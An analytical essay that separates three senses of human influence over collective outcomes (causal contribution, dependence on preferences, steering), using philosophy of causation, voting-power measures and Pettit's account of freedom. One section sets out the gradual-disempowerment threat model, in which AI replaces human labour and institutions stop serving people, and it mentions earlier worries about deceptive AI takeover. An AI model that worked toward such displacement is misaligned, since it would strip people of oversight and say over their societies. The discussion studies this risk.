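# Causal contribution, counterfactual dependence and steering: three senses of human influence over collective outcomes

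## What are the three kinds of human influence, and why separate them?

Human influence over society is the capacity of people, alone or together, to affect outcomes that no one person produces alone, such as the price of housing, a law or the spread of a religion. Philosophers of causation, social choice theorists and political scientists have each studied part of it. Since 2025 it has also figured in a debate about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could slowly push people out of running their own societies. The phrase "humans influence what happens" causes trouble in that debate because it can mean three things: that people's actions help to cause an outcome, that the outcome depends on what people want, or that someone is guiding it on purpose. All three are true of a person cooking dinner, which is perhaps why people use one word for them in everyday speech, but not all three are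 true of a town's supply of bread.

### A town's bread

Imagine a town that gets through about 8,000 loaves a day. Farmers grow the wheat, millers grind it, a dozen bakers work through the night and drivers carry the loaves to the shops. What these people do is among the actual causes that together produce the day's bread, and that is all *causal contribution* means. It makes no demand on their motives or their knowledge. A driver who thinks only about getting home contributes as surely as a baker who loves the trade. (Philosophers have several formal tests for what counts as a cause, and the tests disagree about some cases in which many people each do a little.)

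Now suppose many households started eating rice in the evening. Loaves would go stale on the shelves, each baker would cut the next batch, and after a week or two the town might be down to 6,000 loaves. The outcome would have been different if people's preferences had been different. This is *counterfactual dependence*, or *dependence* for short. Unlike contribution, it concerns something that did not happen. A visitor who watched every oven for a month would learn who bakes the bread, but would still have to work out what the bakers would do if tastes changed.

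Nobody, though, decides on the total of 8,000 loaves. Each baker has a number in mind for one shop, watches what sells and bakes more or less the next night. No one does this for the whole town, and quite possibly no one knows the total. *Steering* means that a person or an organised group has a goal for an outcome, keeps track of it, and effectively corrects departures from the goal or stands ready to. This excludes a man who writes to the newspaper every week demanding 9,000 loaves, because his letters have no effect, but includes a supervisor who is ready to step in and has had no cause to. By this definition, the bakers steer the output of their own shops, but no one steers the town's bread supply.

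In *The Company of Strangers*, the economist Paul Seabright (2010) recalls meeting the official who directed bread production in St Petersburg, about two years after the Soviet Union broke up. The official was keen to move to a market system and asked who was in charge of London's bread. Nobody is, and Seabright thinks the official was right to find this strange. Frédéric Bastiat had marvelled at the same thing in nineteenth-century Paris, where eighty departments worked every day to feed the city "without concert", in a passage that Mises Wire reprints. Seabright's main example is a shirt, which perhaps 20 million people buy on any given day. The cotton in his came from India and the collar linings from Brazil, workers in Malaysia assembled it, and no one involved had a plan for the world's shirts. Some of the firms direct thousands of employees, but even the largest accounts for a tiny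 fraction of the whole. Seabright attributes this to "tunnel vision", by which people can do their own part well while knowing and caring little about the overall result.

Suppose a wartime food office fixes the town's total at 5,000 loaves, counts the flour and sends inspectors to any bakery that doesn't comply. The office now steers the total. The bakers contribute just as they did before, but the total depends on the office's preferences, and a household can no longer change it by wanting more bread.

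### Getting what one wants

The town's households want about 8,000 loaves and get about 8,000. This is *match*, which means that the outcome is what people want, whatever the reason. A well-functioning market has both match and dependence, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose, however, that the bread came from a distant factory under a fixed contract for 8,000 loaves a day, signed years ago on a lucky guess. The shelves would look the same and residents would say they were just as content. The difference would appear only when tastes changed and the factory kept sending 8,000 loaves to people who now wanted 6,000 or 10,000.

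An outcome can also depend on what people want without matching it. Suppose a rumour of shortage leads every household to try to buy two extra loaves, so the shelves are bare by nine o'clock and half the town goes without. The bare shelves depend on what households wanted, though no household wanted that result. Steering can also occur without a match, as when the food office steers very well towards a total that residents dislike.

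People's satisfaction at a given moment is therefore weak evidence of how much influence they have. If the fixed contract replaced the bakers on a day when it happened to suit everyone, households would lose their influence over the bread supply and might not notice for years.

### Whose influence, and over what?

Each of these claims needs a subject (one person, a group, humanity) and an outcome (a price, a law, the long-run course of society), because changing either can change whether the claim is true.

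| Subject and outcome | Contribution | Dependence | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One household, the town's total | Tiny | Hardly any: no baker changes a batch for one loaf | No |
| All households together, the town's total | Yes, by buying | Yes | No |
| One baker, one shop's batch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity, the rise of agriculture | Yes: people did the farming | Doubtful, if competition drove it | No |

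The entry on agriculture follows Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which counts the rise of farming among the great changes that nobody chose and attributes it to competitive pressure. If groups that farmed crowded out groups that did not, a widespread preference for foraging might have had less effect on whether farming spread than on which groups took it up.

The bakers show that individual steering does not add up to collective steering, since each baker steers but the bakers as a body do not. The engineer Edward Lee makes the same point in *Are We Losing Control?* (2022) about the worry that "we" are losing control of technology. He finds it absurd that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything, so anyone who has this worry must mean some smaller group, and it is seldom clear whether that group is the engineers of Silicon Valley, the investors of Wall Street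 or the politicians.

The choice of outcome matters as much. *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) points out that people steer well at small and medium scale, such as when they put up buildings or run mass vaccination campaigns. They seldom try to settle what international politics should look like in fifty years, and often fail when they do. A forum post by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, uses the example of the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have only slightly less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives.

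Whether a lack of steering is bad also depends on the outcome. Seabright observes that a passenger would be alarmed to learn that nobody was in charge of the aeroplane, while nobody minds that English poetry has no one in charge. People on an aeroplane have much the same goal and share the same fate, surprises can defeat any fixed set of rules, and the job is small enough for one person. Poetry has no agreed goal, a bad poem harms few people, and a whole culture's poetry could be directed only crudely. Seabright puts the supply of shirts nearer to poetry. The long-run course of society is harder to place, because people share a fate, as on the aeroplane, but have never agreed on a goal, and there is too much for any one person to control.

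### The argument about gradual disempowerment

*Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that humans permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI step by step replaces human participation. A paper by six researchers set it out in January 2025, and a version came out that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Most earlier warnings about AI had described an abrupt takeover by machines that deceive or overpower people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that small, ordinary improvements in AI could bring people to a similar end without any such plot. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by a careers-advice organisation, breaks their argument into six claims, which in paraphrase run as follows:

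1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems serve human interests tolerably well today. Wars and pollution count against this, but on the whole humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.
2. Several things keep the systems that way: voting, consumer demand, and their reliance on human labour and thought.
3. Systems that come to rely on AI instead will serve human interests less well.
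4. AI may win key roles from people partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, and this could make the systems worse still for humans.
5. Failure in one system makes failure in others more likely, as when powerful economic actors bend a government to their purposes.
6. People could in this way lose power bit by bit, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case die out.

In this story, the AI systems do as they are told, and competition drives the handover without anyone needing to want people out of the way. A financial firm whose AI trades better than its rivals' staff makes money, so the rivals adopt AI too. Later, a corporate board that overrules its AI's advice may see its share price fall.

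The second claim contains two different ways people keep institutions serving them. One is what Kulveit and colleagues call explicit control mechanisms, and their examples are voting and consumer choice. People do something that expresses a preference, and the institution reacts. For example, a household that finds its baker's bread too salty buys elsewhere.

The other route, *implicit alignment*, needs no such act. Institutions serve people because they rely on human labour and thought. A mayor who cares only about tax receipts still has a reason to keep the streets safe and the water clean, because the receipts come from bakers, drivers and teachers who must be healthy enough to work and content enough to stay. Residents may therefore get a decent town without asking for it.

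David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, relies heavily on this second mechanism. He told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their people well for two or three hundred years because they needed them, and that freedom, private property and self-determination turned out to be the best way to produce growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. A state that could get its revenue, administration and army from machines would lose that reason to treat its people well. Elections might continue, but Duvenaud expects competition between states to favour those that give their citizens less of a say.

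Some objections are about how likely any of this is. 80,000 Hours, which is very uncertain, mentions the hope that capable AI advisers would help people see the danger and deal with it. Duvenaud calls that the biggest reason for hope, but replies that people can all see a bad outcome coming and still fail to coordinate against it. Another objection is about meaning, which forecasts can't settle.

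### Who was in control before?

The lay summary of *Position* warns of "a gradual loss of control of our own civilization". Losing control implies having had it, and critics can fairly ask who did. Lee had already rejected that premise in 2022, writing, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He argues that technology develops more by something like natural selection than by design, with engineers supplying the variations. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that every fishing boat in Brittany is copied from another and that bad boats sink before anyone can copy them, so the sea determines which designs survive.

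Garfinkel's post, which predates the paper, draws a similar conclusion from history. Over ten thousand years, nobody decided that farming should displace foraging, that slavery should become common or that states should grow more complex. He thinks no generation really gets to choose the future while competition stays strong. Even Duvenaud accepts much of this, saying that human control over states is "already very weak in a lot of ways", most obviously in North Korea but also to a degree in the West.

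If control means steering, the critics have a strong case, at least about humanity's control over the long-run course of society. But their case doesn't rule out dependence or contribution. Lee himself remarks that if Facebook's users had been happy to pay for social networking, a quite different design might have emerged. That is a claim of dependence, and it is consistent with his denial that anyone had control. The engineers in his account clearly contribute, since they supply the variations. He denies that there is deliberate, top-down direction, except that he thinks people can still nudge the process.

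Garfinkel offers three replacements for talk of lost control. Even the most powerful individuals might come to have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them, people's preferences might go unfulfilled to an unusual degree, or humanity might miss a rare chance to take charge of its future through strong coordination. In this report's terms, the worry about powerless individuals is mainly about dependence, with single people as the subject and their own lives among the outcomes. Unfulfilled preferences are a failure of match, and the missed chance concerns steering that people have not yet had. Garfinkel also insists, in reply to a commenter, that whether the outcome will be worse is a separate question from whether people will have less freedom to choose it. If a writer says only that humanity will "lose control", readers can't tell which of these is meant.

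That leaves two questions. Which kind of influence must people have now, and lose later, for the argument about gradual disempowerment to work? And if nobody ever steered the course of society, could people still stop helping to produce it, and could it stop depending on what they want?

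## When do people causally contribute to an outcome?

Whether people could stop helping to produce what happens to their society depends on what counts as helping. One simple standard is the *but-for test*, under which something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist who would otherwise have crossed safely, running the light passes the test. Many legal texts still endorse this test, although Beckers (2020) calls it "painfully inadequate" as a general definition in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*. It works when one person's act determines the outcome, but it often fails when many people act together, as they do in almost every outcome relevant to this report.

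### Three walkers and a tree trunk

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, imagine three walkers, here called Ana, Ben and Carla, who find an injured jogger under a fallen tree trunk. Two people are enough to lift the trunk, but all three lift it and free the jogger. Had Ana stood aside, Ben and Carla would have managed without her, so she fails the but-for test. The same is true of Ben and Carla, so the test implies that none of the three helped. Nor was anyone's lift sufficient, since nobody could raise the trunk alone.

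This is *overdetermination*, where more causes are present than the outcome needs, so no single one is necessary. The three walkers pass the test as a group, because the jogger would have stayed put if none of them had lifted. But we can't tell from this which individuals helped, because the group would still pass if we added a child picking up twigs nearby.

The usual repair is the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and most scholars think he improved on them, according to Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*. Wright's idea is to stop asking whether the outcome needed Ana and to ask whether some set of things that really happened was enough for the outcome, and whether that set needed Ana. Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions.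 On the weak version, an event is a cause of an outcome if there is a set of events such that:

1. the event belongs to the set;
2. everything in the set actually happened;
3. the set is sufficient for the outcome, but would not be without the event.

The strong version makes the third condition stricter by requiring the set to be *minimal*, meaning that it would stop being sufficient if any one member were missing.

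One walker's lift is never enough, but any two are, and each pair fails if either member lets go. So there are three minimal sufficient sets (Ana and Ben, Ana and Carla, and Ben and Carla). Each walker belongs to two of them, and all three walkers pass both tests. The set of all three lifts is also sufficient, but no particular walker's lift is necessary, which is why the but-for test goes wrong.

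The child with the twigs fails both versions of the test, since no set needs the twigs. The same people are always causes under both versions, because if a set needs Ana but also contains the child, removing the child leaves a smaller set that still needs Ana. The versions give different results only when someone counts the sets, as Braham and van Hees go on to do.

The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of English law in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a case about whether business insurance policies covered losses from the COVID-19 pandemic. The court unanimously accepted that something can be a factual cause of a loss without being necessary or sufficient for it.

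### A baker and a standby machine

Suppose a baker, Ruth, kneads the dough for one of the town's shops. The owner has installed a machine that makes exactly the same dough, and it starts at three in the morning if nobody has begun by then. Ruth begins at two, so the machine never starts. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the outcome but a backup would have produced it otherwise. It differs from the tree trunk example because the surplus lifter did lift, while the machine did nothing.

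Ruth made the dough, but she fails the but-for test because the shop would have had the same loaves without her. The NESS test can count her kneading as a cause, since the kneading, the flour and the hot oven were together enough for bread, and the flour and oven would not have been enough without the kneading. The problem is that the machine seems to pass as well, because a machine on standby, flour and an oven were together enough to guarantee loaves whether Ruth came or not.

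Wright's reply, as Beckers explains it, is that "sufficient" has to mean causally sufficient. The facts must fulfil all the conditions of a causal law that leads to the loaves, and being able to deduce the loaves from a list of facts is not enough. One condition for making dough by machine is that the machine runs. It didn't run, so its set of conditions was incomplete and the machine was not a cause.

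Beckers wants to keep part of the but-for test. In an earlier definition, he and Joost Vennekens required a cause to pass the NESS test and to have some alternative that would not have caused the same outcome. Ruth's kneading fails the second condition. If she had stayed at home, her absence would have started the machine, so staying at home would also have caused the loaves. Beckers now weakens that condition so that actions like hers count as causes. He takes it for granted that they should, even though the bread did not depend on her.

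### Measuring who contributed more

Besides saying whether someone contributed to an outcome, people say that one person contributed more than another, and several philosophers have tried to quantify how much each person contributed.

Braham and van Hees accept that membership of a single sufficient set is all or nothing. Their suggestion is that one person may belong to more of these sets than another, and that sets can be counted. They take the number of sufficient sets that need a given person's action and divide it by the total of those numbers for everyone:

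*share of person i = (sufficient sets that need i) ÷ (the same count, added up over all persons)*

Each of the three walkers has a count of 2 out of a total of 6, so each has a share of one third. The formula generalises the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, which was designed to measure power in voting bodies.

The count uses the weak version of the test because counting only minimal sets can give absurd shares. Suppose we change the story so that a weightlifter could raise the trunk alone, any three of four weaker walkers could also raise it, and all five lift. (Braham and van Hees use a committee with the same structure.) If only minimal sets count, the weightlifter belongs to one, consisting of herself, while each of the others belongs to three. Her share is then 1/13 and theirs are 3/13 each, even though she can do alone what takes three of them. If we instead count every sufficient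 set that would be insufficient without her, she can be alone, with any one of the four or with any two, which makes 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 sets. The others still have three each, so she gets 11/23 and they get 3/23 each.

A different measure comes from the ethics of war, where some philosophers argue that civilians contribute too little to an unjust threat to be legitimate targets. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, wanted to know what "too little" could mean. They ask how close each cause came to being sufficient on its own. For causes X₁ to Xₙ that together produced Y, against background conditions b, the degree of contribution of Xᵢ is

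*P(Y given Xᵢ and b) ÷ [P(Y given X₁ and b) + … + P(Y given Xₙ and b)]*

Their example is a car crash caused by a drunk driver and a rainstorm together. The driver was so drunk that almost any distraction would have made him crash, so the probability of a crash given his drunkenness was 0.9. The rain was light, so the probability of a crash given the rain was only 0.2. The drunkenness therefore contributed 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the rain 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18.

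A person's degree of causal contribution depends heavily on things other than the act itself. Beebee and Kaiserman point out that a worker who tightens the screws on a tank engine contributes very little if many others could have done it and inspectors check the screws repeatedly, but may contribute a lot if only one specialist could have noticed the loose screw. In Ruth's case, suppose that the flour arrives on half of all nights, Ruth turns up on half, and the two are independent. With no machine, the probability of loaves is 0.5 given Ruth and 0.5 given the flour, so her degree is one half. If the bakery adds a standby machine that works nine times out of ten, the probability of loaves given the flour rises to 0.95, and Ruth's degree falls to 0.5/1.45, or about a third, even though she kneads exactly as before.

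Braham and van Hees's index has trouble here too. They count a set as sufficient if the outcome follows no matter what everyone else does. With a perfectly reliable machine in the background, the flour alone would meet that condition, and Ruth's share would drop to zero. So both numbers depend partly on what would have happened otherwise, and a reader who sees only the number can't tell how much.

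### Does causation really have degrees?

Carolina Sartorio thinks it is a mistake to look for a measure of causal contribution. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, a summary of her 2020 article "More of a Cause?", she describes someone cooking a bean dish. The black beans make up much of the dish, but red or pinto beans would have done as well. The cilantro is a small ingredient that nothing else can replace. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, while the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between these two standards for deciding which ingredient contributed more. She concludes that causation only appears to come in degrees.

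Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies that disagreement about degrees of causation does not show that there are none. Utilitarians and Kantians sometimes disagree about whether an act is right, and hardly anyone infers that rightness is an illusion. He also argues that denying degrees would require giving up too much, because historians, doctors and courts all compare the importance of causes. In one of his examples, a tank needs ten gallons of water. Suzy pours in seven gallons, Timmy pours in three, and nobody else has any. Both contributions are necessary and neither is sufficient, yet it seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more.

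The example supports him less than it seems to, because the effect is an amount of water, which can be divided. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, distinguish being more of a cause of something from causing more of it. Suzy supplied more of the water, and we can say so without supposing that causation has degrees. When the effect can't be divided, as with a death, they would appeal directly to whatever made one person seem to be more of a cause, such as having made the death more likely, an approach they call "cutting out the middleman".

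Their best example is their own paper. One author did almost no work on it but had the idea without which it might not have existed. A second put in most of the hours, on tasks that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. Anyone asking who contributed most therefore needs to say which kind of contribution they mean. They also do not think that the rankings for different kinds of contribution can be merged into an overall one. They draw on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method of combining rankings can meet four reasonable-looking conditions at once: handling any set of rankings, respecting unanimity, comparing two items without regard to a third, and not letting one ranking always decide.

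Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, take the more practical approach of choosing a measure that suits their purpose, which is to assess moral responsibility. If it takes ten units of a chemical to kill the fish in a river, and one company dumps nine units while another dumps one, both companies' actions were necessary. A measure of necessity can't distinguish them, though the first company seems much more to blame. For this purpose, they therefore prefer to measure how close each company's action came to being sufficient.

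In 2026, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg reopened the dispute with *Degrees of Token Causality*, a paper for that year's meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association. They argue that people do think about particular causes in degrees and that science needs them to. Baron and colleagues had suggested that people who give middling answers in experiments may be unsure whether something was a cause. Illari and colleagues answer with experiments in which some participants were completely confident that a cause was weak. They also mention a British map of the influences on obesity, which has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. A bare list of that length is little use to anyone who wants to know what to change. They don't think that judging causes by degree requires one correct measure, just as improving a diet doesn't require agreement on how to score it.

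The psychological evidence is good evidence about how people think. Illari and colleagues mostly use it for that, since they say they are not taking a metaphysical position. The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Baron and colleagues accept that probabilities, amounts and closeness to necessity are all real and useful, and Illari and colleagues accept that none of these is the single true measure. They now disagree largely about whether to call them degrees of causation. Any number that either side offers makes sense only once someone has specified what it measures.

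### What "60% of the work" leaves out

A statement such as "humans do 60% of the work" is therefore incomplete. It might mean that people put in 60% of the hours, or that they produced 60% of something divisible. In Demirtas's example of the second meaning, Suzy picks 600 of an orchard's 1,000 apples and Billy picks the other 400. The statement might also mean that people contributed to degree 0.6 to something indivisible, such as the passing of a law. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs warn that causing part of an outcome is not the same as causing all of it to some degree.

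Even in the apple example, the fact that Suzy picked 600 apples that day doesn't imply that only 400 would have been picked without her. Billy might have worked later, or the owner might have sent in a machine.

The gap is easy to calculate in the tree trunk example. Suppose robots join the three walkers, and each robot is as strong as a person. The table shows the three people's combined share on Braham and van Hees's index.

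| Who lifts | How many the trunk needs | Human share | If the people had not lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 2 | 100% | The trunk stays down |
| 3 people, 1 robot | 2 | 75% | The trunk stays down |
| 3 people, 2 robots | 2 | 60% | The robots lift it |
| 3 people, 2 robots | 5 | 60% | The trunk stays down |

In the third row there are ten possible pairs of lifters and each lifter belongs to four, so the three people have 12 of the 20 memberships, or 60%. In the fourth row the trunk is heavier and all five lifters are needed, so the people's share is again 60%. The share is the same even though the people could all have left in the third row without making any difference to the jogger, while in the fourth row the trunk could not have been lifted if any of them had left.

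The human share also falls from 100% to 60%, although the people lift just as hard throughout, because the index divides a fixed total among all participants. Most of this fall is unrelated to whether the people are still needed. The first robot lowers their share by 25 points, even though the jogger relies on them as much as before. Adding the second robot lowers it by only 15 more, although the people are then no longer needed.

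Braham and van Hees note a similar gap between contribution and power. In one of their cases, a litre of poison is enough to kill the fish in a river. One firm dumps two litres and another dumps half a litre. The index assigns a fifth of the contribution to the firm that dumped less, although that firm could not have killed the fish alone or saved them by dumping nothing.

People can be needed for a result without determining it. The last row of the table shows that the rescue needed the people's effort, but not whether their wishes shaped what they were lifting or why. The bakers under the wartime food office were also needed, but they had no say in the total.

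## When does an outcome depend on what people want?

To find out whether people have a say in an outcome, as the bakers under the wartime food office did not, we have to compare what happens with what would have happened if they had wanted something else. A convenient way to write this down is as a function, a rule that takes everyone's preferences as its input and gives an outcome:

*outcome = g(preferences of person 1, preferences of person 2, …, preferences of person n)*

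Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, uses a function of this kind to represent how citizens' attitudes influence government policy. In the town, *g* gives fewer loaves when many households switch to rice, but under the distant factory's fixed contract, *g* would give 8,000 loaves whatever the households wanted.

A claim that an outcome depends on what people want is indefinite until we specify whose preferences change, by how much, and what stays the same. If one household switches to rice, the total stays at 8,000. If a thousand households switch, it falls. But if we hold the bakers' plans constant, as we would when asking only about tomorrow morning, the total stays at 8,000 even if a thousand households switch, and more loaves go stale.

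*Influence in Weighted Committees* makes these choices explicit for committees that decide among three or more options. It treats every combination of members' rankings as equally likely and changes one member's ranking at random. That member's influence is the probability that this changes the committee's decision.

### A landslide

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine a place with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters, which regularly holds a referendum on white supremacy. Every white voter votes for it and every black voter votes against, so it passes by two to one. The measure would still pass if any one white voter switched sides. It would fail if they all voted no, and 500,001 of them switching would be enough, so the result depends on what white voters want as a group. Black voters have no such influence even as a group,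 because the measure would pass whichever way they voted.

So a voter may be right that their own vote makes no difference, but it doesn't follow that what voters want makes no difference. This is another case of overdetermination. Each yes voter contributed, as each of the three walkers did, but the result didn't depend on any one of them.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that each white voter in a case like this still has more power than each black voter, because others are disposed to act with him. Ingham and Kolodny reply that this argument works only if we let the wrong things vary when we imagine a different vote. Suppose one white voter had voted no. We might reason that he would have done so only if the social forces that shape white opinion had been different, and that the other white voters would then have voted no as well. It then seems that if he had voted no, a majority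 would have voted no with him. Philosophers call this reasoning *backtracking*, which means changing the past to account for the imagined change.

In one counterexample to backtracking, a man called Jones prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. A backtracker would say that if Jones hadn't prayed, the forecast must have been dry, so it probably wouldn't have rained. By that reasoning, Jones has power over the weather. We can avoid this conclusion by holding the past fixed up to the moment of the change. The forecast is then still for rain, and it would have rained without the prayer.

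It is easy to make the same mistake with statistics by treating correlation as dependence. Ingham and Kolodny mention two newspapers that always report the same events. It doesn't follow that either would have dropped a story if the other had. Policy and public opinion can also move together because something else affects both, which is one difficulty in testing empirically whether policy follows opinion.

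### Power and luck

People can also get what they want when the outcome doesn't depend on their wanting it. The political theorist Brian Barry called this "luck" in a 1980 article, which Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss at length in *Power and Luck*. Barry defined power as a person's ability to move outcomes from what they would otherwise have been toward what she wants. Luck is the probability that she gets what she wants without trying, and *decisiveness* is how much that probability rises if she tries. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, more outcomes will suit Mexico, which makes it luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

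For voting, these ideas can be made exact. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that any such measurement needs two inputs: the voting rule and a probability for each possible pattern of votes. A voter is *successful* if the result is the one she voted for. She is *decisive* if, in addition, the result would have been different had she voted the other way. What remains is success without decisiveness, which *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) identifies with Barry's luck:

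*success = decisiveness + luck*

Take a council of three that decides by majority, and suppose all eight patterns of votes are equally likely. For any one member, three things can happen:

| The other two members | Probability | Does she get her way? | Would the result change if she switched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote as she does | 1/4 | Yes | No |
| They split | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Both vote against her | 1/4 | No | No |

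Her probability of success is therefore 3/4, the sum of a 1/2 probability that her vote decides the outcome and a 1/4 probability that she would have got her way regardless.

These numbers also fit the formula *2 × success = 1 + decisiveness*, which holds for every voting rule when all patterns are equally likely. Knowing one quantity is then enough to calculate the other, which encouraged some scholars to treat the two as the same thing. The Banzhaf index measures decisiveness, and one well-known paper called a measure of success "nothing but the Banzhaf index in disguise". *Success versus decisiveness* proves that the formula holds for every rule only if all patterns are equally likely. Suppose instead that the three councillors are like-minded and always vote the same way. Each of them always gets her way, but no single vote ever changes the outcome, so success is 1 and decisiveness is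 0.

Success can also depend on which way someone votes. If the council needs unanimity to pass anything, a member who votes no always gets her way, while one who votes yes gets it only a quarter of the time. The no voter's success overstates her power to block, because in three-quarters of the cases where she votes no, at least one colleague has also voted no and the proposal would have failed even if she had voted yes.

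Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, use "success" for outcomes that agree with what someone did, such as how she voted, and "satisfaction" for outcomes that agree with what she wanted. The two coincide if everyone votes simultaneously and sincerely, but they can differ when some people never get to vote. Van den Brink and Steffen credit Matthew Braham with an example in which someone who wants to be rich is lying on a beach when a passing seagull drops a diamond in his lap. He is satisfied, though he attempted nothing. Here, "match" means satisfaction in this sense.

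The political scientist Keith Dowding, whose work Lukes and Haglund criticise, argues that some groups are *systematically* lucky, not just lucky by chance, because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. His main example is capitalists, who benefit because elections and short time horizons keep any government from moving to socialism. He suggests testing whether capitalists are powerful or only lucky by seeing whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

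Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists can constrain politicians without trying to, since a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how capitalists behave in the ordinary course of business. This is a good objection, because an outcome can depend on what people want without any effort on their part. If investors would move their money after a policy they disliked, and ministers know this, policy may depend on what investors want even if nobody lobbies.

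Lukes and Haglund also argue that chance alone can't explain why outcomes repeatedly match someone's interests. That is true, but Dowding doesn't say otherwise, and a regular match may have causes other than the preferences of the people who benefit, as with the distant factory that sends the town 8,000 loaves every day.

### The unconscious patient

The economist Amartya Sen gave an example of the opposite kind, in which a person does nothing and the outcome still depends on what she wants. A patient is unconscious, and her doctors know that she would refuse a certain treatment. They think going without it will reduce her chances of recovery, but they withhold it because of her wishes. Sen calls this *indirect liberty*. What the person would have chosen determines what happens, though someone else may do the choosing, whereas under *direct liberty* her own choice determines it. By this standard,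 it doesn't matter who carries out the person's wishes, so perhaps an AI system could.

The philosopher David Enoch discusses an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion to survive and can't consent to it. The doctors' reasons for giving blood affect whether the treatment depends on what the patient wants. If a hospital gives blood to everyone who arrives in that state, most of them will get what they would have chosen, but the treatment doesn't depend on their wishes. It would if the staff looked for a card refusing blood and obeyed any card they found.

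In *Capability and Freedom*, Philip Pettit (2001) defends Sen and makes the same demand. He says a person has a *decisive preference* only if she gets what she wants because she wants it, and "not for any other reason". Not everyone accepts that this is liberty. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, Sugden (1985) argues that Sen's theory rests on a misleading account of liberty and that Sen's defence of it fails. But the patient's treatment depends on her wishes whether or not that counts as liberty.

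### A kindly master

Pettit sets two conditions for a preference to be decisive. One is that the person would get whichever option he preferred. If a man gets A when he prefers A, but would also get A if he preferred B, his preference is not decisive. Without this condition, a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison.

Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, makes a related complaint about economics. Suppose a shopper picks brown bread from a shelf of twenty kinds, and the next day the shop stocks only brown. Standard economic theory would treat her as exactly as well off as before, because she still gets the loaf she would have chosen. The match is perfect on both days, but on the second she would get brown bread even if she wanted rye. (The system that responds to people's preferences may also shape them, as Lukes and Haglund argue powerful actors do through ideology and the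 media.)

Pettit's other condition is that the effect of a preference must not depend on the goodwill of someone more powerful. Suppose a master lets his servant do as he likes. The servant can marry or stay single, whichever he prefers, but only while the master remains kind. Pettit calls such a preference *favour-dependent* and denies that it is enough for freedom. His argument parallels the one about prison. If favour were enough, a servant with a harsh master could free himself by learning to flatter him.

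Pettit gives a larger-scale example of an oil-rich ruler who decides on a whim to spend his income on his poor subjects. He hires excellent teachers, subsidises helicopters for public use and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. Nobody has to accept any of it. Pettit grants that the people are far better off than before and may well stay so. He objects that they can choose all this only because one man happens to be willing to let them.

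G. A. Cohen, whose criticism of Sen prompted Pettit's article, thought that what matters is having access to such advantages, however one got them. Pettit suspects that Cohen overlooked cases like the ruler's. Niko Kolodny, Ingham's co-author on majorities, disagrees with Pettit about the ideal behind this condition. He would replace freedom from domination with freedom from subordination, or inferiority. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) compares the two ideals.

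We can write the servant's case as a function with an extra input:

*outcome = g(servant's preferences, master's mood)*

While the master is kind, the outcome depends in the plain sense on what the servant wants, because the servant's life would go differently if he wanted something else. If the master's mood changes, the outcome may stop following the servant's preferences. Pettit's condition is stricter because it doesn't let us hold the master's mood fixed. This matters to anyone asking how people could lose their influence, because a servant can lose his even if he doesn't change at all. Pettit allows that independence of favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for others to impose their will.

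### Control by people who do nothing

Suppose a retired woman lets her nephew look after her garden. He plants what she likes, so she never gives him instructions, but she would take the job back if he dug up the roses. Pettit calls this *virtual control*. Her preferences limit his work without guiding it day to day, and she lets the arrangement continue only because it suits her. If she couldn't dismiss him, or never looked at the garden, it would only be luck that the garden matched her preferences.

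Pettit's *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009) separates the distinction between active and virtual control from Sen's distinction between direct and indirect control. An unconscious patient makes no choice, so her control is indirect, but it is still active because her wishes guide what the doctors do.

Sen had also used the example of police who prevent street crime. Most people don't want to be mugged, and the police serve that wish without instructions from each person. Cohen suspected that Sen's examples often show wishes that merely happen to come true. Pettit answers that the police act as they do because citizens want safe streets, and that citizens would force the police to change if they stopped acting that way.

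As Pettit acknowledges, this answer assumes that each citizen wants what citizens in general want. If only one woman stopped caring about street crime, the patrols would continue. What the police do hardly depends on her wishes, even though it may depend on the wishes of citizens taken together.

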